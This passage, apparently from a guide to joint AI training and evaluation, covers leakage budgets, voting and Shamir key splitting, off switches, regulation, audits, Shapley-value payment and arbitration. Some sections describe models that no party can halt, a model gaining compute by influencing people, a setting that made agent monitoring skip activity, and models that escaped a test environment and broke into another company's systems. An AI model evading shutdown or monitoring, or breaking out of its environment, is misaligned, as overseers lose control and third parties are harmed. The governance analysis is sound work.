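| Strength of one internal signal for 1,000 questions | 0.004 MB | 0 | 0 |
| Remaining | 8.4 MB | 1,000 | 1 |

If the evaluator then asks to record the activations of every layer for those 1,000 questions, the software blocks the request, which would output the 13 billion numbers calculated earlier, or 26 GB at two bytes each. The evaluator can ask for another summary of a few kilobytes instead. It can run the safety test only once more, unless the answers stay in the enclave and an approved program grades them there.

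The account should not reset at the end of the year, because the evaluator still has everything it received. The hospital can start a new ε budget for new patients, but not for patients whose records it has already used. A small update to the lab's model does not justify a reset either, since most of what the evaluator learned about the old version will still be true of the new one.

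## Deciding who may approve, change and stop the computation

A leakage budget works only if the parties have agreed who may change it. Someone also has to decide whether an evaluator gets another run, whether a new partner may join, and when to stop a run that is going wrong. Labs A and B have specified what their filter job computes, but they still need rules for these decisions and a way to enforce them.

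### Six decisions and four ways to make them

The parties to a joint run make at least six kinds of decision: whom to admit, what code to approve, what data to use, which results to release, whether to deploy the finished model and when to halt the run. They can require unanimity or a majority, or leave the decision to a lead party or a regulator. The table assumes that lab A, lab B and the regulator have one vote each, and that any lead party is lab A.

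| Decision | All three must agree | Two of three | Lab A leads | The regulator decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting a member | any one can keep a newcomer out | B may have to work with a rival it voted against | A picks everyone's partners | neither lab can refuse a partner |
| Approving code | any one can block a leak, or a needed repair | A and the regulator can run code that B rejects | A can approve its own code | the regulator has to judge the code alone |
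| Choosing data | any one can keep its data out | two can vote to use the third's data | A can tailor the filter to its own products | the regulator can demand data that neither lab offers |
| Releasing results | any one can bury a bad score | two can publish over the third's objection | A can bury a bad score | the labs cannot stop publication |
| Deploying the model | any one can hold up the filter | two can deploy it without the third | A can deploy it or shelve it | neither lab can deploy it without permission |
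| Halting | any one can keep the run going | two can stop it | only A can stop it | only the regulator can stop it |

If a proposal needs k of n votes, any k members can pass it and any n − k + 1 can block it. In a group of three, a single member can block a proposal that needs all three votes. If it needs only two, blocking it takes two members, and any two can outvote the third. A lead party or regulator with sole authority can overrule everyone else, whose only option is then to leave.

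In the last row of the table, unanimity has the opposite of its usual effect. Requiring everyone's consent protects a party from code it distrusts, but requiring it for a halt lets one member keep a dangerous run going. Parties that want to be able to stop a run reliably should instead require unanimous consent to continue it.

The labs would probably want a different rule for each decision. Each lab should decide alone on its own data. Everyone whose secrets a program handles should approve that program. The parties should agree on the rules for releasing the score before the run, because a lab that has seen a bad score has a reason to block its release. They could let any member pause the run for three days and require two votes to stop it for longer, so that B can react to an emergency but cannot alone end a project that mainly benefits A.

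### Turning votes into keys

Software can enforce a vote that would otherwise bind only the people who respect it. In the Gemini pilot, the enclave would not run until both sides had approved the code. Each approval should specify the hash of the code, the committed data, the permitted output and the number of runs. Otherwise one party could reuse an approval for a different job.

The parties can also split a decryption key so that a set number of them must cooperate to use it. Adi Shamir's 1979 method does this with a straight line. Suppose the key to the finished filter is 42 and numbers wrap around at 101. The enclave that creates the key picks a random slope, 17, and gives each party the height of the line at a different point.

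- Lab A, at point 1, gets 42 + 17 = 59.
- Lab B, at point 2, gets 42 + 34 = 76.
- The regulator, at point 3, gets 42 + 51 = 93.

Two points determine a line. Between A's point and B's, the line rises by 17 in one step, so they subtract 17 from 59 to get the key, 42. Between A's point and the regulator's, it rises by 34 over two steps, which gives the same slope and the same key. One share alone reveals nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a slope that fits the share. Lab A's 59 could equally come from a key of 50 and a slope of 9. For a three-of-five rule, the enclave would use a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

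| Coalition | What it can do |
|---|---|
| A and B | deploy the filter without the regulator |
| A and the regulator | deploy it over B's objection |
| B and the regulator | deploy it over A's objection |
| Any one alone | neither open the filter nor stop the other two |

This differs from the labs' original specification, which gives each lab one piece of the filter and the regulator none. Under that two-of-two rule, either lab can block deployment for ever, and the filter is lost if either loses its piece. A two-of-three rule removes both dangers, but B now has to worry about A and the regulator acting together.

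The three should use this key only for the filter. If it also decrypted the regulator's 1,000 test requests, A and B could together read them, and if it decrypted B's collection, A and the regulator could read that. Each owner should keep the key to its own secrets and release it only to an enclave that passes attestation.

Assembling a key also exposes it. If A and B combine their shares on A's computer, A can keep the key and ignore every later vote. To prevent this, they can send the shares to an enclave that uses the key and then deletes it. They can also use threshold decryption, in which each party applies its own share to the encrypted file and nobody assembles the key.

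### The power to switch off

Whoever launches and pays for a cloud machine can shut it down regardless of how the parties vote, and so can the cloud provider. A lab that pays for its own evaluation could therefore end the test if it expects a poor result. The parties can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to report every aborted run, and by keeping encrypted checkpoints with a second provider so that the other parties can resume the run.

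The enclave can give several parties control of an off switch by requiring fresh permission at intervals. Suppose it stops after every 500 training steps unless all three members have signed for the next 500. Any member can then halt the run within 500 steps by not signing. The drawback is that a broken connection also halts it.

All these switches work only while the weights stay inside the controlled system. Once two members have decrypted the filter and copied it to their own machines, the members can no longer withdraw it by vote.

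### A model that nobody can turn off

Some researchers want to build models that no member can withdraw or take away. In protocol learning, people contribute computing power over the internet and receive part-ownership of the model in return. The model stays divided among their machines, and customers can use it only through the network. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Alexander Long (2024) says the most significant long-term risk of this approach is that such a model is difficult to halt. Long works at Pluralis Research, which trained Pluralis-8B this way.

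A company can stop a model by cutting the power to its own data centre, but a network can keep a model running as long as enough members stay online to hold all its parts. For example, a model might have 16 stages, with five copies of each, on 80 machines with separate owners. If the remaining owners can restore missing stages from saved copies, 16 machines are enough to run it, so by the formula for blocking, 80 − 16 + 1 = 65 owners would have to quit to stop it. Even without saved copies, if half the machines left at random at once, the chance that at least one copy of every stage would remain is (1 − 0.5⁵)¹⁶, or about 60%.

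The owners would also have a reason to stay, because they earn money from a useful model. Stopping the computation would require every newcomer to turn down that income too. Long adds that a model that can influence people might get more computing power for itself. The network could be very large, since paid schemes have attracted a lot of resources before. By Long's figures, Bitcoin mining used an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times what the 350,000 H100s Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw.

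Outsiders might stop a dangerous training run by joining it and contributing bad gradients until the model fails. This would no longer work if the network could easily verify every contribution, because it would reject the sabotage along with ordinary cheating. Long thinks physically disrupting communications might then be the only way left to intervene.

Long nevertheless argues that protocol learning reduces risk overall. One company can change its model in secret, and anyone who downloads open weights can strip out the safeguards. In a shared network, many participants have to agree before anyone can retrain the model for a harmful purpose. Outsiders would also know the training data and methods, which companies usually hide. This does help prevent misuse by a single party, but it depends on a system of collective decisions that the paper does not design, and it helps little if most owners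 profit from the misuse.

The later work on unextractable models weakens the argument about openness. Long and colleagues concede that their method prevents anyone from inspecting or disabling the weights, and that people could use it to host harmful services without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour, enforce rules on its use and publish measurements continuously. Such monitoring could catch harmful answers but would probably miss a backdoor that nobody had triggered. Testing the model's internals would also be harder, because each random transform changes the activations at the boundaries between stages. An evaluator who had found a signal for "this is a test" would need to find it again after the next transform, unless the participants transformed the signal too.

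A few known partners can avoid the no-off problem by choosing who holds which copies. If three companies divide a model into three stages and each holds one, any one of them can stop it. If the first company instead holds stages one and three, the second holds one and two, and the third holds two and three, they have another two-of-three rule, under which any two companies can run the model and none can run it alone. But each company then holds two thirds of the weights and might be able to train the missing third.

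### Competition, export and data-protection law

Voting rules can raise problems under competition law. The EU (Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union) and the US (section 1 of the Sherman Act) forbid agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Rivals may do research together, but they risk breaking these laws if they share prices or launch plans, or if one can veto the other's products. Labs A and B should therefore limit their vetoes to the joint filter and write down the grounds for using them. An enclave can hide each lab's data from the other, but their votes may still reveal when a lab intends to launch something.

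An EU regulation from 2023 exempts many joint research agreements between rivals with a combined market share of up to 25%. One condition is that all parties get full access to the final results for further research and, with some exceptions, for commercial use. An agreement that lets no partner extract the model could fail this condition. It would not automatically be illegal, but the partners would have to justify it on its own merits. In the US, federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. A statute still protects research ventures from triple damages if they notify the government.

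Export law matters when a partner or employee is foreign, or when a machine is abroad. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule to control the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. Limits on advanced AI chips have also changed repeatedly, and a partner might be allowed to receive a model but not the hardware to run it.

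US export rules exempt some transfers of technology that stays encrypted from sender to recipient, but the exemption may not cover weights that an enclave abroad decrypts to use them. Knowingly handing over a decryption key can also require the same licence as handing over the technology it unlocks. Partners in different countries should therefore take legal advice before they distribute key shares, as well as before they move weights.

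Under the GDPR, organisations that jointly decide why and how to use personal data share responsibility for it as joint controllers. The EU's highest court has held that an organisation can be a joint controller without ever seeing the data. A lab that votes on which of an EU hospital's patient records to use may therefore take on legal duties to the patients, even if an enclave hides every record from it. In the US, the health department applies its privacy rules to cloud companies that store encrypted patient records, even if the companies have no key.

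Banks in the EU have had to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act since January 2025. If a technology supplier supports a critical function, the contract must let the bank and its supervisors inspect and audit the supplier, and the bank needs a plan for leaving that supplier. A bank could hardly rely on a network for such a function if nobody can inspect the network.

### Which rules require outside access

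The EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. Signing is voluntary, and signatories are exempt in some cases, such as when they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Under the Code, "appropriate" access means best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose matching these three standards to black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for large gains in ability, and white-box access for the most consequential releases. Under the stricter AI Act, the European Commission can demand access for its own evaluations, ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine companies that refuse.

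Illinois has gone further than any other US state. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires a yearly independent audit of companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and develop models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the audit must check whether the company complies with the act and assess its internal controls. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) adds that the auditor must receive all reasonably necessary materials without redactions. The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer.

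Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. But DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The auditor may therefore see much more than the officials who are supposed to act on the findings.

Joint training also raises the question of which partner is the responsible developer under this law. If four companies each contribute 3 × 10²⁵ operations, none reaches the threshold alone, but their combined total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ exceeds it. The partners should name the responsible developer in their contract before a regulator or court has to choose one.

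Federal arrangements are weaker. A June 2026 order created a 30-day window in which US security agencies can examine the models most capable of cyberattacks before release, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stresses that companies may refuse and the government cannot block a launch. In December, six companies that had signed a White House accord in September agreed on dates for carrying it out. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to do the following:

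- by 31 December 2026, form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet seen anything. A bill in the House of Representatives would require much more. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes licensed verifiers who could see unredacted records at any time.

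| Text | Must the company take part? | Access for outsiders | What outsiders can do about a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | only if it signs | "appropriate" | report what they find |
| Illinois SB 315 | yes, from 2028 | all materials reasonably necessary | report and recommend |
| US review of June 2026 | no | early use of some models | advise, but not block |
| White House timetable | no | no level set with the dates | depends on the contract |
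| House bill of July 2026 | yes, if it becomes law | unredacted records at any time | refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the government within 72 hours |

### Assessors, auditors and a shared data centre

An embedded assessor works inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes the first two cases, both in 2026. One person from the evaluator METR spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents. Changing a single setting caused an agent's activity to be mislabelled, so the monitoring skipped it. METR thought that anyone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems would probably have missed this.

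In the other case, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI after its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The assessors could not query the model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the assignment. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host assessors, and Anthropic's head promised to do so permanently.

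The paper recommends continuous access, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a narrow right for the company to redact secrets but not embarrassing findings. If the company ignores a serious problem, the assessors should be able to take it to the board and eventually to a government body. A permanent presence has precedents. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and bank supervisors have staff on site at the largest banks.

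In a joint run, an assessor embedded at lab A may also see what lab B has entrusted to A. B should therefore have a say in the assessor's terms, including a waiting period before the assessor may work for a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

Independent auditors compare a company's claims and practices with an agreed standard, then publish a conclusion for people who cannot see the evidence. They need not be on site all year. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out deception on any important point, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. An audit also goes out of date when the model changes, so Brundage and colleagues want conclusions to lapse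 once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They also suggest a separate body that could withdraw accreditation from auditors who are too lenient with paying clients.

Neither arrangement would satisfy rival states, which have no common regulator to accredit an auditor or enforce a contract. For agreements between states, researchers at Oxford have proposed a mutually verified data centre, which both sides can check. Both states would need to approve every program and every release, and either would want the power to halt a run by withholding its signature.

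The building would be the weak point, because the country it stands in could cut off the electricity or send in soldiers. Moving the centre to neutral territory would only give that power to a third government. Split keys would limit what anyone gained by force. If the machines erased their keys when someone tampered with them, a state that seized the building would get hardware and encrypted files, but would still need the other state's share of the key to read them.

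## Settling payments, ownership and disputes

Once a joint model exists, its makers have to divide the money it earns, agree on who owns it and decide who will settle disputes. The voting rules described above do not settle these questions. One party can own the whole model even if another contributed half its value, and the owner may still owe the others money.

### Paying for computing, data or effect

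Suppose three hospitals, North, East and West, train a tumour detector together and license it for $1 million. North contributes 1,000 scans, East 200 and West 50. West supplies 60% of the computing time, and the other two supply 20% each.

Computing time is the easiest contribution to measure, but paying by the hour gives hospitals with slower machines more money for the same work. Scans are also easy to count, but a hospital can pad its collection with near-duplicates. Because the buyer is paying for accuracy, the hospitals may prefer to pay each member for its effect on accuracy. To do that, they need to know how well the detector would have worked without that member's contribution.

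The usual measure is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s. It considers every order in which the parties could have joined, notes how much each one improves the result on joining, and averages these amounts. If v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on the data of group S, and |S| is the number of members, party i's value among n parties is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

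The sum covers every group S that does not contain i, including the empty group.

Suppose guessing gives 50% accuracy. North's scans alone give 70%, East's 66% and West's 60%. North and East together reach 80%, North and West 82%, East and West 74%, and all three 90%.

| Order of joining | North adds | East adds | West adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, East, West | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| North, West, East | 20 | 8 | 12 |
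| East, North, West | 14 | 16 | 10 |
| East, West, North | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| West, North, East | 22 | 8 | 10 |
| West, East, North | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| **Average** | **18** | **12** | **10** |

The averages add up to 40 points, the full improvement from 50% to 90%. The three ways of paying give very different results:

| Paid by | North | East | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $200,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
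| Scans | $800,000 | $160,000 | $40,000 |
| Shapley value | $450,000 | $300,000 | $250,000 |

*On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) explains the appeal of the Shapley value. It is the only measure that meets all four of these conditions: the payments add up to the whole gain, equal contributors get equal amounts, a party that never adds anything gets nothing, and the values from separate tasks can be added together.

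These conditions do not determine what the hospitals should measure. If the test scans come mostly from North's patients, North's data will look more valuable. The last few points of accuracy may also be worth more to a buyer than the first few. The hospitals should therefore settle the test set and the formula before anyone knows who will benefit.

### Estimating the value for large models

The three hospitals want one detector but need seven training runs, one for each possible group of hospitals. Twenty parties would need more than a million runs. *Local Shapley* (2026) identifies this retraining as the main computational burden.

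One shortcut is to sample the orders. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses 64 random orders, so 20 parties would need at most 1,280 runs, and it trains small stand-in models instead of the real one. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes another shortcut, which works because later additions to a large data set usually change little. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) cites a method that estimates the values during a single training run. A survey, *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), also covers scores that need no training.

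In federated averaging, a coordinator can save each party's updates and combine them in different ways to approximate the models that different subsets of the parties would have trained. GTG-Shapley does this for a sample of the orders in which parties could join, and skips rounds in which the model hardly improved.

Leave-one-out, the common method that needs the least computation, compares the full model with a model that lacks one party's contribution. It gives North 16 points, East 8 and West 10, so West now ranks above East, and 6 of the 40 points are not assigned to anyone. If two hospitals held identical scans, leave-one-out would give both of them zero, because either could leave without making the model worse.

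The Shapley value is also hard to apply to language models, because it gives weight to very small groups and a language model trained on very little text produces nothing useful. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets a minimum amount of data.

Scoring also conflicts with privacy. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that most scoring methods need each party's separate update, which secure aggregation hides. A party could calculate its own leave-one-out score by subtracting its update from the total, but it would then be reporting the figure that determines its pay. The parties could calculate the scores in an enclave instead.

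### How a party can inflate its share

A company can raise its Shapley value by pretending to be several companies. Lee and colleagues call this a shell company attack. Suppose one batch of data improves a model by 24 points, two batches by 30 and three by 33. Company A has one batch and company B has two.

A adds 24 points if it joins first and 3 if it joins second, so its value is the average, 13.5, and B's is 19.5. If B splits into two subsidiaries with one batch each, all three participants are alike and get 11 points each. B's total rises to 22 and A's falls to 11, although nobody's data has changed.

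Lee and colleagues propose valuing each record separately and adding up the values for each owner, so that splitting has no effect on an owner's total. They also found a fast way to estimate the totals. In the example, A would get 11 points, the lower figure, whether or not B split. An owner may still gain by duplicating records, an older trick known as the copier attack. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) cites work showing that parties who split their data for a larger payout can also make the joint model worse.

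A participant can also tamper with its updates. Pejo and colleagues designed one attack that raises the attacker's own score and another that lowers a chosen rival's, and both worked across a range of tests. Even when everyone was honest, changing only the method of combining updates shifted scores substantially. A contract that pays by contribution therefore has to name that method as well as the scoring formula. Without a central server, participants can misreport scores or inflate each other's. *TRIP-Shapley* (2025) reduced this inflation in a test with 25 participants.

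Pejo and colleagues mention MELLODDY, a drug-discovery project among competing pharmaceutical companies, as a real case that needs fair scoring. They do not report that the companies paid each other based on such scores, and none of the studies discussed here documents payments of this kind between AI labs.

### Testing a partner's data before the deal

All these values become known only after the parties have combined their data. Before signing, a company may want evidence that a partner's data would help. Asghar, Lu and colleagues offer a protocol for this in *Practical, Private Assurance of the Value of Collaboration via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025). In their example, two antivirus companies have malware samples. The second has paid experts to label its samples by type and does not want to give the labels away.

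1. The second company sends its samples openly, with encrypted labels.
2. The first company runs its neural network on the samples and uses the encrypted labels to compute an encrypted gradient.
3. It adds encrypted noise that the second company has supplied, and a random mask of its own.
4. The second company decrypts the result, which the mask makes unreadable to it, and sends it back.
5. The first company removes the mask, updates its network with the noisy gradient and continues. At the end, it measures accuracy on its own test set.

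Both companies learn whether accuracy improved. The noise protects individual labels through differential privacy and also keeps the trial model worse than the model they could train after a deal. The second company can choose the amount of noise so that the first sees a gain but still has a reason to sign.

| Test data | Records | First company alone | Trial model | Data combined openly | Running time | Preparation | Traffic |
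|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flowers) | 150 | 72.9% | 78.2% | 84.7% | 11 minutes | 59 minutes | 58 MB |
| Abrupto (synthetic) | 10,000 | 84.0% | 88.5% | 90.8% | 4.5 hours | 44 hours | 1.6 GB |
| Drebin (Android malware) | 16,680 | 85.7% | 88.6% | 94.7% | 23 hours | 60 hours | 2.7 GB |

The privacy parameter ε is 0.2 in the first two rows and 0.5 in the third. In the preparation step, the second company encrypts lists of noise, which it can do before it meets a partner. These times come from the paper's results table, but the paper's text gives shorter ones, such as 150 seconds for Iris after preparation. The networks had only 20 hidden units and ran on a desktop processor. Ordinary software trains the Drebin network in about three seconds.

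Too much noise can make a good partner look useless. With ε = 0.1, the trial model for Drebin reached 70.1%, well below what the first company achieved alone.

The opposite mistake would be to pay for worthless labels. Asghar and colleagues prove that if someone assigns labels without regard to the truth, the chance of an apparent gain of at least δ on m test examples is at most

e^(−2mδ²)

With 400 test examples, the chance of a false gain of 10 percentage points is at most e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000. The proof covers tasks with two classes that are equally common in the test set. It also relies on a condition that can fail if the first company's own data are lopsided. Even random labels may then seem to help.

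The protocol assumes that both companies follow it, and it hides only the labels. Labs A and B could not use it for their filter, because the flagged requests themselves are secret. They could instead train a trial filter in an enclave and release only its accuracy.

### Owning an adapter, a joint model or a score

The law on who owns a model's weights is unsettled. US copyright protects only works with a human author, but a training program generates the weights. Trade-secret law protects weights only while their owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. Partners therefore depend mainly on their contract.

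Ownership of an adapter is separate from ownership of the model it modifies. Meta's licence for Llama 3, for example, lets users own their modifications while Meta keeps its rights in the original. A hospital that owns an adapter for a lab's secret model is in a weaker position than a Llama 3 user, because the adapter is useless if the lab retires the model. The contract should specify how long the lab will keep the model running and whether it may use the adapter for other customers. The ownership terms should also match the technology, because under VeilTune only the company receives the finished adapter, whatever the contract says.

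Joint ownership is the obvious choice for a jointly trained model, but the partners may not expect its default rules. In the US, each co-owner of a patent can exploit it without paying the others, while a co-owner of a copyright can license the work but must share the profits. The partners can avoid these defaults by giving the model to one member or to a jointly owned company, which then licenses it to the others on agreed terms.

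An evaluation produces a score, the model's answers and usually a report. Copyright does not protect facts such as a score, so the contract has to specify who may publish it. The evaluator normally needs to keep its questions, and the lab will want to limit how the answers are used. The lab may reasonably ask to check the report for secrets before publication, but it should not be able to remove a bad result.

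### When a member leaves or fails

A departing member may want to withdraw its data. In FlexOlmo the others can remove the expert trained on that data, but it is hard to remove the influence of one member's records from an ordinary model. The contract could instead bar further training on the data and continue that member's payments for a fixed period. If the member ran some of the model's layers, it may also keep a copy of them, which would make the whole model easier to rebuild. The excludability ratio measures how much easier.

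If a member goes bankrupt, whoever manages its assets may try to sell its share to a competitor. US bankruptcy law often overrides clauses that end a contract because one side becomes insolvent. It also generally lets a licensee of patents, copyrights or trade secrets keep using them if the bankrupt owner abandons the licence. That right is of little use if the only copy of the weights is on a machine that nobody is paying for. Partners can guard against this by dividing an encryption key among themselves and leaving an encrypted copy of the weights with an escrow agent, a neutral company that releases it under agreed conditions.

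Members may also be liable to outsiders. Under the GDPR, a patient harmed by unlawful processing can claim full compensation from any one of the organisations responsible, which can then recover the others' shares from them. A lab should therefore ask a hospital to guarantee that it may lawfully use the records, and check that the hospital could afford to honour the guarantee.

### Deposits and forfeits

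A deposit gives each party something to lose if it fails a check. If cheating saves a party g and the others catch it with probability p, the deposit has to exceed g/p to make cheating unprofitable. If a party could save $10,000 by cheating and a check has a 95% chance of catching it, the deposit has to be about $10,500. But in the earlier example, 300 random checks had only a 0.3% chance of finding a single poisoned step, which would require a deposit of about $3.3 million for the same $10,000 saving. Deposits therefore work better against laziness than against sabotage. US courts may also refuse to enforce a fixed sum that far exceeds any reasonable estimate of the loss.

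Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Inference*, built a prototype that combines such payments with secret-shared models. In federated inference, several organisations use their trained models together to answer a question, without revealing the weights. The client pays through a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it under fixed rules.

1. The client deposits the fee.
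2. The organisations compute the joint answer on secret shares.
3. Each sends the client its share of the answer and a signature confirming that it has finished.
4. The client submits all the signatures, and the smart contract divides the fee equally.

The client receives the answer before the last step, confirmation, and can skip that step to save the transaction cost. If the organisations could claim the fee themselves, they could take it without delivering an answer. Seo and colleagues suggest a refundable deposit. For a $10 fee, the client might put in $15 and get $5 back on confirming. A client who cares only about money will then confirm. However, the signatures still do not prove that the organisations used the right models or computed correctly.

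The split is equal because nobody knows the right answer when the client asks the question. Seo's team tested two alternatives, paying more to models that are confident or to models that agree with the joint answer. They compared each model's share of the payments with its share of the total accuracy, which they could calculate because they had the correct answers. Their fairness score is 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. If the accuracy shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, an equal split scores 0.83. A scheme that pays 25%, 30% and 45%, perhaps because the weakest model is the most confident, scores 0.75.

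When the models had learned from similar data, all the schemes were about equally fair. When the data differed greatly, the alternatives to an equal split sometimes did better and sometimes worse. Over many questions, unequal payments can also show what each model is good at.

Collaboration sometimes produces no gain to divide. In one test with very uneven data, averaging five image classifiers gave 28.6% accuracy, while the best classifier reached 40.5% alone. Seo and colleagues ran these tests on small models with organisations that followed the protocol, so the results do not show how competing labs would behave with real money at stake.

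### Who can settle which dispute

| Who decides | Suitable disputes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Technical referee | whether a step followed the agreed program | cannot judge whether the program was suitable |
| Deposit with automatic forfeit | frequent, small breaches that software can detect | may punish an innocent hardware error |
| Arbitrator | breach of contract, quality of a test | binds only those who agreed to arbitration |
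| Court | claims involving outsiders, enforcement of an arbitrator's award | often slow, and hearings are usually public |
| Regulator | lawfulness of data use, public safety | seldom decides what partners owe each other |

A machine can settle a dispute if the parties have reduced the question to a calculation and committed to the inputs. Verde, for example, searches for the first differing operation. Software can also check whether an evaluator used the agreed questions, or whether a release exceeded the leakage budget. It cannot establish whether patients gave valid consent, because that depends on documents, conversations and law. It also cannot determine whether a test was fair unless the parties have already agreed on what fairness means.

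For disputes that need judgement, JAMS (2024), a US company that provides arbitrators, has special rules for AI. A party that has to produce a model, its software or its training data gives access only to experts, in a secure environment that the party sets up. The experts may not remove anything from that environment. If both sides ask, the arbitrator appoints the experts, and the two sides normally split the cost.

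The rules set deadlines, which the arbitrator can extend. The other side has 14 days to answer a claim. After a preliminary conference, the parties have up to 75 days to gather factual evidence, and the hearing starts within another 60. The arbitrator decides within 30 days after the hearing closes. With a five-day hearing, that makes about 170 days from the conference to the decision. In an emergency, JAMS usually appoints a temporary arbitrator within 24 hours. Arbitrators can order a party to pay or to carry out the contract.

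A confidentiality order applies automatically. JAMS's *Dispute Resolution in the AI Age* calls this cheaper and more efficient than asking a court for one. That is plausible, but JAMS is advertising its own service.

### A disputed score

Suppose a hospital has agreed to pay a lab $2 million if the lab's model gets at least 800 of an evaluator's 1,000 secret questions right. An enclave runs the test and reports 710 correct answers. The lab complains that the enclave used an old version of the model, that the evaluator changed the questions, that the grading was wrong and that the test was unfair. The hospital, the lab and the evaluator have all accepted JAMS's rules.

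The first two complaints take minutes to settle. The enclave's signed report contains hashes of the model and the questions. The model's hash matches the one the lab published before the test, and the questions' hashes match the evaluator's earlier ones. Neither side has to reveal anything else.

Settling the grading complaint takes both a rerun of the grading program and human judgement. The rerun in the enclave gives 710 again, so the program worked as written. But the arbitrator's expert notices that it rejects "twelve" when the answer key contains "12". A corrected program finds 12 such answers. Under the contract, answers should count if their meaning is right, so the arbitrator raises the score to 722.

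To assess the complaint about fairness, the expert reads 200 randomly chosen questions on the evaluator's premises and checks each one against its fingerprint. Six are ambiguous, which suggests that the whole test has about 30 flawed questions, and probably no more than about 65. Even if the lab got credit for 65 more answers, its score would be 787. The arbitrator rules that the hospital owes nothing and that the evaluator must publish the corrected score.

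| Party | Shows everyone | Shows only the expert | Keeps hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | hash of the model, its version and settings | nothing further in this case | weights |
| Evaluator | fingerprints, purpose of the test, scoring rules | 200 questions and the grading program | the other 800 questions |
| Cloud provider | signed report from the enclave | records of errors and restarts | other customers' data |

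The ruling covers only the contract. A medical regulator could still decide that a model scoring 800 was unsafe for patients, and a patient could complain about the use of their records.

A dispute over the Gemini pilot would have been harder to resolve. Google DeepMind (2026) describes cryptographic evidence that the weights and questions stayed private, but this would not show that the grading was right. OpenMined reports that Google could not see the answers, so Google would have had to rely on the evaluators for evidence about the grading, while the evaluators relied on Google's services to verify the enclave. When money or a product launch depends on a test, the parties should agree beforehand on a neutral host and on an expert who may read the graded answers if someone complains.
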